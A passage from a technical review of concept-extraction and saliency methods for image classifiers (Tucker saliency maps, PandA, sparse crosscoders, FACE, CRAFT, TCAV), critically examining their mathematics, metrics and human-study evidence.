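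Other measures improved by varying amounts. On the self-supervised networks, the share of photographs for which the masked version raised the classifier's confidence rose by 26% to 47% in relative terms. The overlap between the maps and hand-drawn outlines of objects rose from 21–26% to 28–40%. Masking a photograph with TSM changed the network's own output less than masking it with EigenCAM, reducing the squared error by 32% to 73%. The preprint's claim of a 50% improvement on all metrics is therefore too strong, although every self-supervised network improved on every measure. TSM and MTSM take about 2.5 times as long as EigenCAM.

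One example suggests that the maps reflect the training task. For a photograph of a gymnast, the supervised networks' maps highlighted the gymnast and the beam, while the self-supervised networks' maps also highlighted the crowd. Bouayed and colleagues suggest that the background helps a self-supervised network distinguish photographs. This is plausible, but establishing it would take more than a few photographs.

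### Where does the gain come from?

The tensor explanation runs into a mathematical problem. Let $F_{(1)}$ be the array flattened to one row per channel, which is just the transpose of EigenCAM's matrix $M$. If the Tucker decomposition keeps every direction on every axis, then

$$
F_{(1)}F_{(1)}^{\top}=U\,G_{(1)}G_{(1)}^{\top}\,U^{\top},
$$

where $U$ is the channel basis and $G_{(1)}$ is the core, flattened in the same way. The bases for height and width have cancelled out because they are square and orthonormal. In the HOSVD, the middle matrix $G_{(1)}G_{(1)}^{\top}$ is diagonal, so the columns of $U$ are the singular vectors of the flattened matrix. Tucker and EigenCAM must then find the same first vector, with the same singular values, apart from an arbitrary sign.

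Keeping fewer directions for height or width would change the channel vectors, but the code printed in the preprint keeps every direction. According to rTensor's *Tucker Decomposition*, a manual page for another implementation, a Tucker decomposition without truncation is the same as the HOSVD. Therefore, neither truncation nor a better estimate of the first vector can explain the gain.

Centring is a more likely cause. The printed code for the multivector EigenCAM subtracts each channel's average over the positions before the SVD, while the Tucker code does not. Bouayed and colleagues took their EigenCAM implementation from the public library pytorch-grad-cam, which seems to centre too. Matching code in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, includes a comment that the picture comes out negative without centring. The original EigenCAM formula has no centring.

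Suppose, for example, that a layer has one channel and four positions, with activations of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Without centring, the map is proportional to the activations and highlights the last position. Centring turns them into −1, −1, −1 and 3. The SVD may return either this vector or its negative, since the sign is arbitrary. If the program then sets negative values to zero, the map highlights either the last position or the other three, depending on the sign. Taking absolute values instead gives 1, 1, 1 and 3 either way. The pytorch-grad-cam library now lists a variant of EigenCAM that corrects the sign.

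Centring could also explain why the first Tucker vector seemed to capture more of the variance than the first SVD vector on most of the networks. After a ReLU, the average activation is often the strongest direction in the data, so subtracting it leaves a weaker first direction.

Taking absolute values matters less on its own. If no activation is negative and the matrix is not centred, the first singular vector can be chosen with no negative entries, so taking absolute values only corrects the sign. It has a larger effect after centring, in networks with negative activations, and for the later vectors in the multivector versions. The multivector EigenCAM, which uses the flattened, centred matrix and absolute values, beats TSM on four of the five self-supervised networks, so flattening can hardly have been the main obstacle.

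The printed code also seems to contain an indexing mistake. TensorLy, the software that computes the Tucker decomposition, returns a channel matrix whose columns are the singular vectors, but the code takes the first row, which contains one entry from every singular vector. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, so at most 49 of the vectors have a non-zero singular value, and the rest only complete the basis. If this code produced the published results, TSM's channel weights depended little on the first singular vector.

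The maps may score so well simply because they cover more of the photograph. A map equal to 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect average drop of zero. The other measures give some protection against this, since such a map would never raise the classifier's confidence. Two controls that need little computation would help: EigenCAM without centring but with absolute values, which should match a correctly indexed TSM exactly, and a map with random channel weights. Bouayed and colleagues report neither. Their maps may still be useful, but the results do not show that the tensor structure makes them useful.

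### PandA: parts and appearances

Better evidence for a tensor model comes from networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns random numbers into a synthetic photograph through a series of convolutional layers. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, factorise the activations of one such layer. For image $i$, let $Z_i$ have a row for each channel and a column for each position. The model is

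$$
Z_i\approx A\,\Lambda_i\,P^{\top},\qquad P\ge0 .
$$

Columns of $A$ are appearances (mixes of channels), columns of $P$ are parts (regions of the frame), and $\Lambda_i$ records how much of each appearance is present at each part of this image. This is a Tucker model that leaves the image axis uncompressed. In the lake example,

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
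\Lambda_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad
\Lambda_{\text{lake}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first row of $\Lambda_{\text{lake}}$ puts the sky's appearance at both the top and the bottom.

Oldfield and colleagues find $A$ and $P$ by minimising

$$
\sum_i\big\|Z_i-A(A^{\top}Z_iP)P^{\top}\big\|_F^2\qquad\text{with } P\ge0 .
$$

A good reconstruction pushes the columns of $P$ towards being orthonormal. Two non-negative columns can be orthogonal only if no position has a positive weight in both, so the parts tend to cover separate regions. The appearances may contain negative numbers. The algorithm takes a gradient step for each matrix in turn and sets any negative entries of $P$ to zero.

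To edit an image, the user adds a multiple of one appearance at one part and runs the rest of the generator. The user can therefore check an appearance by its effect on the picture, which is a stronger test than looking at top images. In five generators with quite different designs, the method often found an appearance for "background". Adding it over an object replaced the object with a background that suited the photograph.

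The numerical test used 10,000 edits of synthetic faces for each of four features. The score is the size of the change outside the target region divided by the size of the change inside it, so lower is better.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Best of five earlier methods | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 1.87 |

PandA's edits are clearly the most local, especially for the nose and the smile. A score near 1 still means the total change outside the region is about as large as the change inside, although spread over a larger area. Fitting PandA took 0.87 minutes, compared with at least 177 minutes for the three main competitors.

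The longer version, *Bilinear Models of Parts and Appearances in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2024), includes an ablation on whether to keep height and width apart. When they had separate bases, the parts no longer matched meaningful regions. Separate bases force each pattern to be a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal one, which suits a rectangle but not a shape such as two eyes on a tilted face. Merging height and width helped only when combined with non-negativity, because without it the parts spread over the whole frame. This goes against the argument for Tucker Saliency Maps, in which merging height and width is the fault to be corrected.

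Separate axes can suit a different purpose. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier method that used separate bases for channels, height and width. Changes along the channel basis mostly affected style, such as hair colour, while changes along the other two mostly affected geometry, such as the direction of a face. A pattern that varies smoothly across the frame is well suited to turning a head.

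PandA has the same difficulty with position as the coupled factorisation, because its parts are fixed regions. It works best on aligned faces and less well on animals, cars and unusual poses. For these, Oldfield and colleagues keep the appearances and refit $P$ for each image. In late layers with large grids, even the refitted parts could group a cat's face with its ears. The 2024 version reduces this by using only the similarities between positions that are among each other's nearest neighbours. When PandA is used to edit images, removing a tree leaves its shadow behind, and adding an appearance in an arbitrary place can make the picture unrealistic.

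PandA could be applied to a classifier's activations with little change. An analyst would get regions, channel mixes and a small table for each image, instead of the single weight per factor in the coupled model. PandA would still describe one layer at a time.

### Sparse crosscoders

The closest modern relative of the coupled objective comes from work on language models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one code. If $a^l$ is the activation vector in layer $l$ for one input, the code $f$ and the reconstructions are

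$$
f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_lW^l_{\text{enc}}a^l+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^l=W^l_{\text{dec}}f+b^l ,
$$

and training minimises, over many inputs,

$$
\sum_l\|a^l-\hat a^l\|^2+\lambda\sum_rf_r\sum_l\|w^l_r\| ,
$$

where $w^l_r$ is column $r$ of $W^l_{\text{dec}}$. The first term is the coupled reconstruction error in another notation. The code $f$ corresponds to an image's column of $F$, and $W^l_{\text{dec}}$ corresponds to $O_j$.

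A crosscoder differs from the coupled model in three main ways. It usually has thousands of features or more, with only a few active for any input, whereas the coupled model has perhaps 20 factors. Its decoder weights can be negative, as in semi-NMF. It also learns a function that computes the code for a new input in one calculation, while the coupled model has to fit a new column of $F$.

Like the group-sparsity penalty described earlier, this penalty tends to keep a feature out of layers where it is not needed, because it adds up the lengths of the feature's columns layer by layer. A feature can still have a different strength in each layer. In Anthropic's experiments, most features were strongest around one layer and faded in the layers before and after it.

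The sum over layers can include layers from two networks, which the title calls model diffing. This would suit the experiments on badly trained digit networks. An analyst could fit the good and bad networks with one shared code and look for features that only one of them uses, instead of comparing two reconstruction errors whose scales may differ.

Crosscoders need inputs that correspond across layers. Transformers meet this need simply, because every layer has one vector for each word or image patch. In a convolutional network, the grid shrinks with depth, so one position in a late layer corresponds to a block of positions in an early one. The analyst could treat each image as one input, but this brings back flattening or averaging. Alternatively, the analyst could join each late position to its block of early positions. This would keep a feature's location while sharing its code between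 layers, which neither ICE nor the coupled factorisation does.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a related method to learn one sparse code for the final layers of three vision transformers, including DINOv2 and SigLIP. During training, it computes the code from one network's activations and uses it to rebuild the activations of all three. A feature that helps rebuild all three is less likely to be a peculiarity of one network. It could still be a simple property of the photographs, so a comparison with an untrained network would be useful here too.

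## Tests of whether the factors matter to the network and to people

A factor can help to rebuild a layer's activations without affecting the network's answer. In photographs of St Bernards, for instance, a "grass" factor may account for much of the activations even if the network could recognise the dogs without it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) use this example in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* to separate finding factors from estimating how much each one matters to the prediction. The coupled objective finds factors but does not estimate their importance.

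### How a small error can change the answer

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) explain in *FACE* why a reconstruction with low error can still change the network's output substantially. Suppose the layers after the factorised one amount to a linear classifier with weights $W$. If the reconstruction differs from the true activations by $\delta$, the class scores change by $W\delta$, so large weights can turn a small $\delta$ into a large change. The softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities, can magnify the change further.

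Here is an example with invented numbers. A network distinguishes tulips from roses using two neurons. The first responds strongly to petals of either kind, and the second responds weakly and only to tulips. With the tulip photograph in the first column and the rose in the second, the activations and the best approximation with one factor are

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\hat A\approx\begin{pmatrix}10.01&9.99\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.
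$$

Suppose the tulip score is 20 times the second activation and the rose score is always 5. With the original activations, the network gives the first photograph a 99.3% probability of being a tulip and the second 0.7%. The approximation leaves only 0.06% of the squared activations unexplained, but it makes the tulip score about 5 for both photographs, so the network gives each roughly even odds of being a tulip or a rose.

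A large error can also be harmless. Halving the first neuron's activations produces a squared error 400 times larger than the one above but does not change the probabilities.

Bhusal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that a low error offers no control over the predictions. With fixed weights, a score cannot change by more than the length of $\delta$ times the most that the weights can stretch a vector. In the example this limit is about $20\times0.25=5$, and the one-factor error changes the score by that much. A small enough error therefore keeps the scores close to their original values, but factorisations of real activations are nowhere near that accurate. In Fel, Boutin and colleagues' experiments, NMF's relative error was between 0.57 and 0.75.

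### Four measurements

The simplest test evaluates all the factors together. The researcher replaces a layer's activations with their reconstruction, the product of the factors, then runs the rest of the network and counts how many images it still classifies correctly.

Concept deletion tests them individually. The researcher ranks the factors by importance, sets the weights of the most important one to zero, then the next, and so on, measuring the accuracy each time. If $\text{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy after deleting $k$ of the $d$ factors, the score in the FACE paper is

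$$
\text{C-Del}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(\text{Acc}_0-\text{Acc}_k\big).
$$

If there are four factors and accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the score is $(0.6+0.9+1+1)/5=0.7$. A higher score means accuracy falls sooner. Fel, Boutin and colleagues instead measure the area under the curve of the network's output, so a lower score is better in their version.

Concept insertion starts with every weight at zero and restores the factors, most important first. The score is the average height of the accuracy curve, and a high score means a few factors are enough to recover the answer.

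The last measurement is the sparsity of the importance scores. Bhusal and colleagues use the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. For scores $I_1\le\dots\le I_d$, it is

$$
\text{C-Gini}=\frac{\sum_i(2i-d-1)\,I_i}{d\sum_iI_i}.
$$

The measure is 0 when all factors are equally important and $(d-1)/d$ when one of the $d$ factors has all the importance. The paper treats a high value as a sign of a simple explanation.

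Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how the factors are ranked, so a poor score can result from bad factors or only from a bad ranking. For the last layer before a linear classifier, Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that several standard importance methods give the best possible ranking for the class score. This is because the class score at that layer is a sum of one contribution per factor, so deleting the largest contributions first lowers it fastest.

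The Sobol indices that CRAFT and FACE use do not always give that order, because they ignore sign. If three factors contribute 3, −2 and 1, the score starts at 2. Deleting them in Sobol order (3, −2, 1) takes the score to −1, then 1, then 0. Deleting them in the order 3, 1, −2 takes it to −1, then −2, then 0.

### FACE: fitting the predictions as well

FACE is a version of CRAFT that adds the network's predictions to the objective. Let $p$ be the class probabilities from the true activations and $q$ those from the reconstruction. For one class of images, with a row of $A$ for each image crop, FACE minimises

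$$
\tfrac12\|A-UW^{\top}\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_cp_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},
$$

over non-negative $U$ and $W$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. For the tulip photograph above, it is about 0.65. Multiplicative updates do not work with this term, so FACE takes gradient steps and sets negative entries to zero.

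Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. They used 10 ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four attributes from CelebA (photographs of celebrities), such as grey hair and wearing a hat. Each method had 25 factors. The networks had classified all 19,000 test images correctly, so any mistake they made on the reconstructed activations came from the factorisation.

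For COCO's "train" class, the ResNet-34 classified only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions correctly, whereas its accuracy on FACE's reconstructions was 100% for every class. Reconstruction could also change the network's probabilities without changing its label. For English springers, a breed of dog, the label stayed correct with all three methods, but the probabilities with ICE and CRAFT were far from the originals.

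Each cell below gives the averages for ICE, CRAFT and FACE, in that order.

| Images and network | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.36 / 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.84 / 0.90 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.47 / 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.65 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 / 0.95 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.87 / 0.95 |
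| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.63 / 0.79 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.57 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.76 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.87 / 0.95 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.21 / 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.37 / 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.90 / 0.93 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.12 / 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.39 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.73 / 0.91 / 0.93 |

FACE scored best throughout. ICE had the lowest reconstruction error in all six rows and the lowest deletion score in all six, which supports the argument that error is a poor guide to faithfulness. (ICE works position by position, so its errors are not strictly comparable with the others.)

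The deletion score partly repeats the reconstruction test. It measures the fall in accuracy from $\text{Acc}_0$, the accuracy on the reconstruction before any deletion. If that accuracy is 40%, the score cannot exceed $0.4\times25/26\approx0.38$, however well the method ranks its factors.

Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the CelebA scores are low because decisions among four classes rely on fewer features. The scores may also be low because accuracy has less room to fall. Once every factor is removed, the activations are all zero and the classifier always gives the same answer. With four classes, that answer is right for one of them, so average accuracy ends no lower than 25%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it can easily end at zero.

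### What the guarantee covers

By a result called Pinsker's inequality,

$$
\sum_c|p_c-q_c|\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} ,
$$

and no single class's probability can change by more than half of the right-hand side. For FACE on ImageNet with the ResNet-34, the average divergence of 0.22 limits the average change in any class's probability to 0.33. The same inequality applies to CRAFT, where the limit is 0.35. On CelebA, FACE's limit is a more useful 0.10.

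The guarantee applies to the reconstruction as a whole, not to individual factors. The KL term depends on $U$ and $W$ only through their product, so it has the same value for two different factorisations with the same product, as in the earlier non-unique example.

It is also doubtful how much the term contributed to the results. For ImageNet and COCO, Bhusal and colleagues chose $\lambda=10^{-5}$. They report that a penalty of this size improves deletion and insertion. Yet in their own sweep on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.302 at every setting from $10^{-25}$, where the term has practically no influence, to $10^{-5}$. (They do not explain why this differs from the 0.220 in the main results.)

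At larger settings the divergence rose, reaching 1.87, which an exact minimum would not allow. To see why, let $R_1$ and $K_1$ be the reconstruction term and the divergence at the best solution for $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $K_2$ those for a larger $\lambda_2$. Each solution is best for its own setting, so

$$
R_1+\lambda_1K_1\le R_2+\lambda_1K_2,\qquad R_2+\lambda_2K_2\le R_1+\lambda_2K_1 .
$$

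Adding these gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(K_2-K_1)\le0$, so the divergence cannot rise. The optimiser must therefore have stopped early or become stuck.

The starting point seems to matter much more. FACE starts from a non-negative version of the SVD. Bhusal and colleagues compared this with a random start on only one class, golf balls, where it raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92 and cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. Running FACE from the same start with $\lambda$ set to zero would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from the KL term.

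Oddly, FACE's scores on ImageNet and COCO are also close to what they would be if one of the 25 factors carried all the evidence for the class. Deleting that factor would then destroy the accuracy at once and restoring it would recover everything, so the deletion score would be 0.96, the insertion score 0.98 and the Gini index 0.96. FACE's Gini index of 0.947 on COCO is possible only if one factor has at least 84% of the total importance.

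A factor that resembles the class's average activation could produce this pattern. The SVD initialisation supplies such a factor, because the first singular vector of non-negative activations is usually close to their average. The factor would be faithful, but the analyst would learn little from it beyond the fact that the images show golf balls. Adding a factor fixed at the class average to CRAFT and scoring it in the same way would test this explanation.

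Saini and Papalexakis recommend the coupled method for cases where labelled data are scarce and the analyst can only run the network forwards. FACE, by contrast, needs gradients through the classifier at every step, and its experiments used labels to select correctly classified images of one class. An analyst with full access to the network loses little by using the classifier, but one with only recorded activations cannot use FACE.

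### NMF compared with other ways of finding factors

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the last layer of an EfficientNetV2, a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2. They averaged the results over 10 ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each. The ranges below cover the three networks.

| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54–0.73 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.66–0.84 |
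| Share of weights that are zero | 0 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.95 |
| Instability | 0.38–0.43 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.04–0.08 |

NMF's error was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's on each network. K-means gives every image one non-zero weight, so its sparsity of 0.95 implies 20 factors. NMF used about six to 11 of the 20 per image. NMF's reconstructions also stayed closer to real activations than PCA's, most clearly on the EfficientNetV2. This may be partly because PCA can produce negative activations.

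To compute the instability score, Fel, Boutin and colleagues fitted each method to several subsets of 1,000 images, paired the factors from different fits to maximise the total match, and measured the angles between the paired factors. The three methods rank in the same order on Hossain and colleagues' scores, given earlier. PCA may do badly because, when two singular values are nearly equal, a slightly different sample rotates the corresponding directions.

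Rerunning the same fit with new random numbers is a different test from changing the data. Akpudo and colleagues note that NMF's factors vary from run to run because it starts from random values. Bhusal and colleagues repeated everything five times, and their results give an idea of the consequences. On ImageNet, the deletion score had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 for ICE, 0.02 to 0.03 for CRAFT and 0.01 for FACE. On CelebA with the MobileNetV2, CRAFT's insertion score varied by 0.12, several times the amount by which it trailed FACE.

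Factors can differ even when their scores are similar. The golf-ball experiment compared the factors themselves, again across subsets of the data. Their agreement was 0.64 out of 1 from a random start and 0.84 from the SVD start. Saini and Papalexakis start from random values, so we should expect some variation in their factors too.

There is much less evidence on sparse autoencoders. Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat them as a fourth form of the same factorisation and show example pictures that one produced for the rabbit class, but leave it out of the table of scores. *Archetypal SAE*, from 2025, proposes a more stable way to learn such factors in large vision models, so instability is evidently a concern with sparse autoencoders too.

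Sparse autoencoders have many more factors than matrix factorisation but use few at a time, so anyone comparing them would have to decide whether to match the total number of factors or the number active at once. Matching the total would put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, while matching the active number would let it select from a much larger set. Deletion tests have a similar problem, since removing one of thousands of narrow features may change little even if the features are accurate.

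### Can people recognise the factors?

In the study behind Zhang and colleagues' preference for NMF in ICE, 157 people recruited online completed a matching task. For each photograph, which had one concept highlighted, they chose the matching row from five rows of example images. Each row illustrated a different concept from the same class. Each person saw five practice photographs and 15 test photographs, and guessing would get 20% right. Each person saw concepts from only one method on one network, which made nine groups of about 17 people.

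| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% ± 9 | 66% ± 14 | 38% ± 6 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% ± 19 | 45% ± 13 | 40% ± 9 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% ± 8 | 79% ± 16 | 57% ± 12 |

NMF beat PCA by 23 to 37 percentage points, a large effect of 1.6 to 4.7 standard deviations. It beat k-means by 3 to 18 points, but the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20%. This probably raised PCA's average most, because its concepts were the hardest to match, so the true gap between NMF and PCA may be slightly wider.

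Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the ResNet-50 for ImageNet, those who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, but both groups reported 78% confidence. The two groups' ratings of how well they understood the explanations were also similar, at 4.0 and 4.3. This is a reason for caution about the tables of named factors in the coupled method's papers, because an analyst can feel sure of a name even when the factor has no recognisable meaning.

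Participants also described each concept in one or two words. Their descriptions agreed significantly more for NMF concepts than for PCA concepts, but only on the birds. Zhang and colleagues chose each test photograph from the 10% that activated its concept most strongly, so the task covered clear cases. It tested whether people could recognise a concept, but didn't test whether they could predict how the network would use it.

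The CRAFT paper includes a smaller test of the same kind. Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five image crops from one class, four of them from the same concept, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People could do this both for concepts and for the sub-concepts from earlier layers. They found the sub-concepts slightly easier, and the difference was statistically significant for participants with no background in machine learning.

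### Do the factors help people predict the network?

CRAFT's main human study tests something closer to the purpose of an explanation. It follows an earlier benchmark, by four of the same researchers, that tested heat maps with 1,150 online participants. Participants study a classifier's decisions and explanations of them, try to work out its rules, and then apply those rules to new images. The three tasks involve a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses red foxes with kit foxes. The percentages below are averages over three sessions.

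| Explanation shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best heat map for the task | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concept pictures only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with each concept's location | 94% | 86% | 52% |

On the huskies and wolves, CRAFT improved people's accuracy by 33 points over no explanation and by 12 over the best heat map, Grad-CAM. On the leaves, it improved accuracy by 11 points over no explanation but by only one over the best heat map, which is probably too little to matter. On the foxes, people who used CRAFT did worse than people with no explanation, perhaps because the concepts suggested a plausible but wrong rule.

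Fel's thesis similarly concludes that heat maps are enough to reveal a bias in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. The fox task, in which people have to understand a subtle failure, is the closest of the three to the hard cases where an analyst would most want help.

For huskies and wolves, most of CRAFT's advantage over Grad-CAM came from showing where each concept was in the photograph. Concept pictures alone were only about two points better than Grad-CAM. The coupled factorisation cannot provide such locations, so its users would have roughly the same information as the people who saw only the concept pictures.

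Neither study tests FACE. Bhusal and colleagues did no study with people, and acknowledge that the effect of the KL term on interpretability is unknown. For "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. They take this to show what the network actually uses. Covering the hair in some photographs and the face in others, then comparing how much each reduces the network's accuracy, would test this more directly.

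### What the coupled method has been through

The main text of Saini and Papalexakis's 2022 paper reports none of the four measurements and no study with people. Its evidence is the factors, pictures shown beside those from LIME and Grad-CAM, CKA scores for different penalties, and scores from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors).

TCAV is the only one of these tests that checks whether a factor's images are related to the network's output. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that show a concept from those of random images, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise a class's score. Saini and Papalexakis took the concepts from their factors.

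This evidence is useful but weaker than evidence from deletion. TCAV learns its own direction from the images, so the TCAV score would be the same if the factor's neuron weights in $O_j$ were completely wrong. A small step along that direction can also raise a class score even if the network doesn't depend on the direction for its answer.

### How to delete a coupled factor

Nothing prevents an analyst from running a deletion test. For one image, let $a$ be the activations of layer $j$, $f$ the image's column of $F$, and $o_r$ column $r$ of $O_j$. To delete factor $r$, the analyst calculates

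$$
a'=\max\big(0,\ a-f_ro_r\big)
$$

entry by entry, puts $a'$ in place of $a$, and runs the remaining layers. The maximum removes negative values, which the layer could not have produced. The fall in the probability of the network's original answer measures the factor's importance for that image. This needs neither labels nor gradients, but the analyst must be able to restart the network from layer $j$.

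Subtracting the factor from the real activations is better here than FACE's approach of deleting it from the reconstruction, because subtraction keeps the part of the activations that the factors miss. Suppose the activations are $(2.2,\,0.9)$ and the factors reproduce them as $(2,\,0)+(0,\,1)$. Subtracting the first factor from the activations leaves $(0.2,\,0.9)$, while deleting it from the reconstruction leaves $(0,\,1)$. The difference is small in this example, but the coupled method uses 20 factors for all 100 classes, whereas CRAFT and FACE use about 25 for a single class, so its factors probably miss much of what separates a tulip from a rose.

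For the same reason, accuracy on reconstructed activations would probably be far below the network's 74%. A separate count of how often the answer stays within the right superclass would be useful, because a factorisation that made the network mistake tulips for roses but never for lorries would still describe something real about the network.

Deletion needs a control, because almost any large change to the activations will reduce the network's accuracy. The analyst could shuffle the entries of $o_r$ among the neurons and subtract the same amount of the shuffled vector. A factor matters if removing it reduces accuracy more than removing its shuffled version does, especially if the loss falls mainly on the classes that the factor supposedly describes. With 3,000 images and 20 factors, the test and the control each take 60,000 partial runs per layer, which is little computation for a small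 ResNet.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that importance estimates became more faithful towards the end of a ResNet-50, so the last analysed layer is the natural place to begin testing.

Sharing $F$ ensures that a factor's patterns in an early and a late layer go with the same images, but not that the early one helps produce the late one. An analyst could test this by deleting "flowers" from the early layer, letting the network recalculate the late layer, and comparing the change there with the late layer's own "flowers" column. If the change resembles that column more than it resembles the other 19, the early pattern helps produce the late one. If not, the two patterns may be linked only by occurring in the same images. Methods limited to one layer do not allow this test.

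## Diagnosing what a network has learned about its classes

An analyst examining a network usually has a practical worry, such as whether it mixes up two classes, recognises ships by the water around them, or will fail on new kinds of photographs. Saini and Papalexakis's main attempt at such a diagnosis with the coupled method is a case study in which they showed CIFAR-100 images to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network can assign only ten labels, and almost none of the new photographs show anything from those ten classes. If it still responds to pickup trucks much as it does to cars, it has probably learned something about vehicles that extends beyond its training images.

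Fitting 20 factors to the pixels and activations, once with the group-sparsity penalty and once with total variation, gave lists of CIFAR-100 classes that the network seemed to treat alike. TCAV was then used to connect these lists to the network's own ten classes.

### How TCAV scores a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure, for example, how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and random pictures, and records one layer's activations for both. The concept direction $v$ is again perpendicular to the linear boundary between the two sets of activations. It has length 1 and points towards the striped side.

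The next step uses real photographs of zebras. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for photograph $x$, and let $h_k$ be the function that the remaining layers apply to get the score of class $k$. The effect of a tiny step towards stripes, and the TCAV score for the whole class, are

$$
S_k(x)=\nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v,\qquad
\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ of class } k \text{ with } S_k(x)>0}{\text{number of images of class } k}.
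$$

If four zebras have effects of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0, the score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the last effect were −5, although the average effect would then be negative. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the signs of the effects and that an analyst could use a measure that accounts for their size.

In a ResNet, the class score before the softmax is a linear function of the last convolutional layer's activations. Its gradient is therefore the same for every image, so every TCAV score at that layer is exactly 0 or 1, however weak the concept's effect. Earlier layers can give intermediate values.

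A set of unrelated pictures also produces a direction. The last stage of the small ResNet-18 has 8,192 neurons, and in that many dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 30 pictures from 30 others perfectly, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard any concept that fails the test.

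Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) say that statistical instability limits the practical use of concept directions. *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a direction can depend strongly on which pictures are used as examples without the concept, a rather arbitrary choice.

### What the factors and scores showed

Saini and Papalexakis used their factors as the concepts, in place of a hand-picked set such as "stripes", and calculated a TCAV score for every combination of a factor and a CIFAR-10 class. These are the main results they discuss:

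| Penalty | Factor's top CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-10 classes with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group sparsity | dolphin, whale, plain | ship, airplane, bird |
| Group sparsity | pickup truck, lawn mower, telephone | automobile, truck |
| Total variation | train, bridge, castle | truck, airplane, ship |
| Total variation | cattle, elephant, camel | cat, deer, horse |

They interpret the pickup trucks and lawn mowers as evidence that the network activates pathways for vehicle features, and give a similar explanation for the large animals. These are reasonable guesses, and the pickup trucks are the more interesting case because CIFAR-10's "truck" and "automobile" classes both exclude them. But the explanation doesn't account for another group-sparsity factor, which combines pickup trucks with chairs and telephones. The link may be a plain, pale background, as with the telephones and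 cockroaches earlier. Many photographs of cars have one too.

The appendix lists all 20 factors for each penalty, and most are harder to name than the ones in the table. With group sparsity they include:

- lion, plate and hamster
- dolphin, cockroach and otter
- apple, cockroach and orange

With total variation, one factor combines cockroaches, chairs and plains, and another combines hamsters, wolves and babies.

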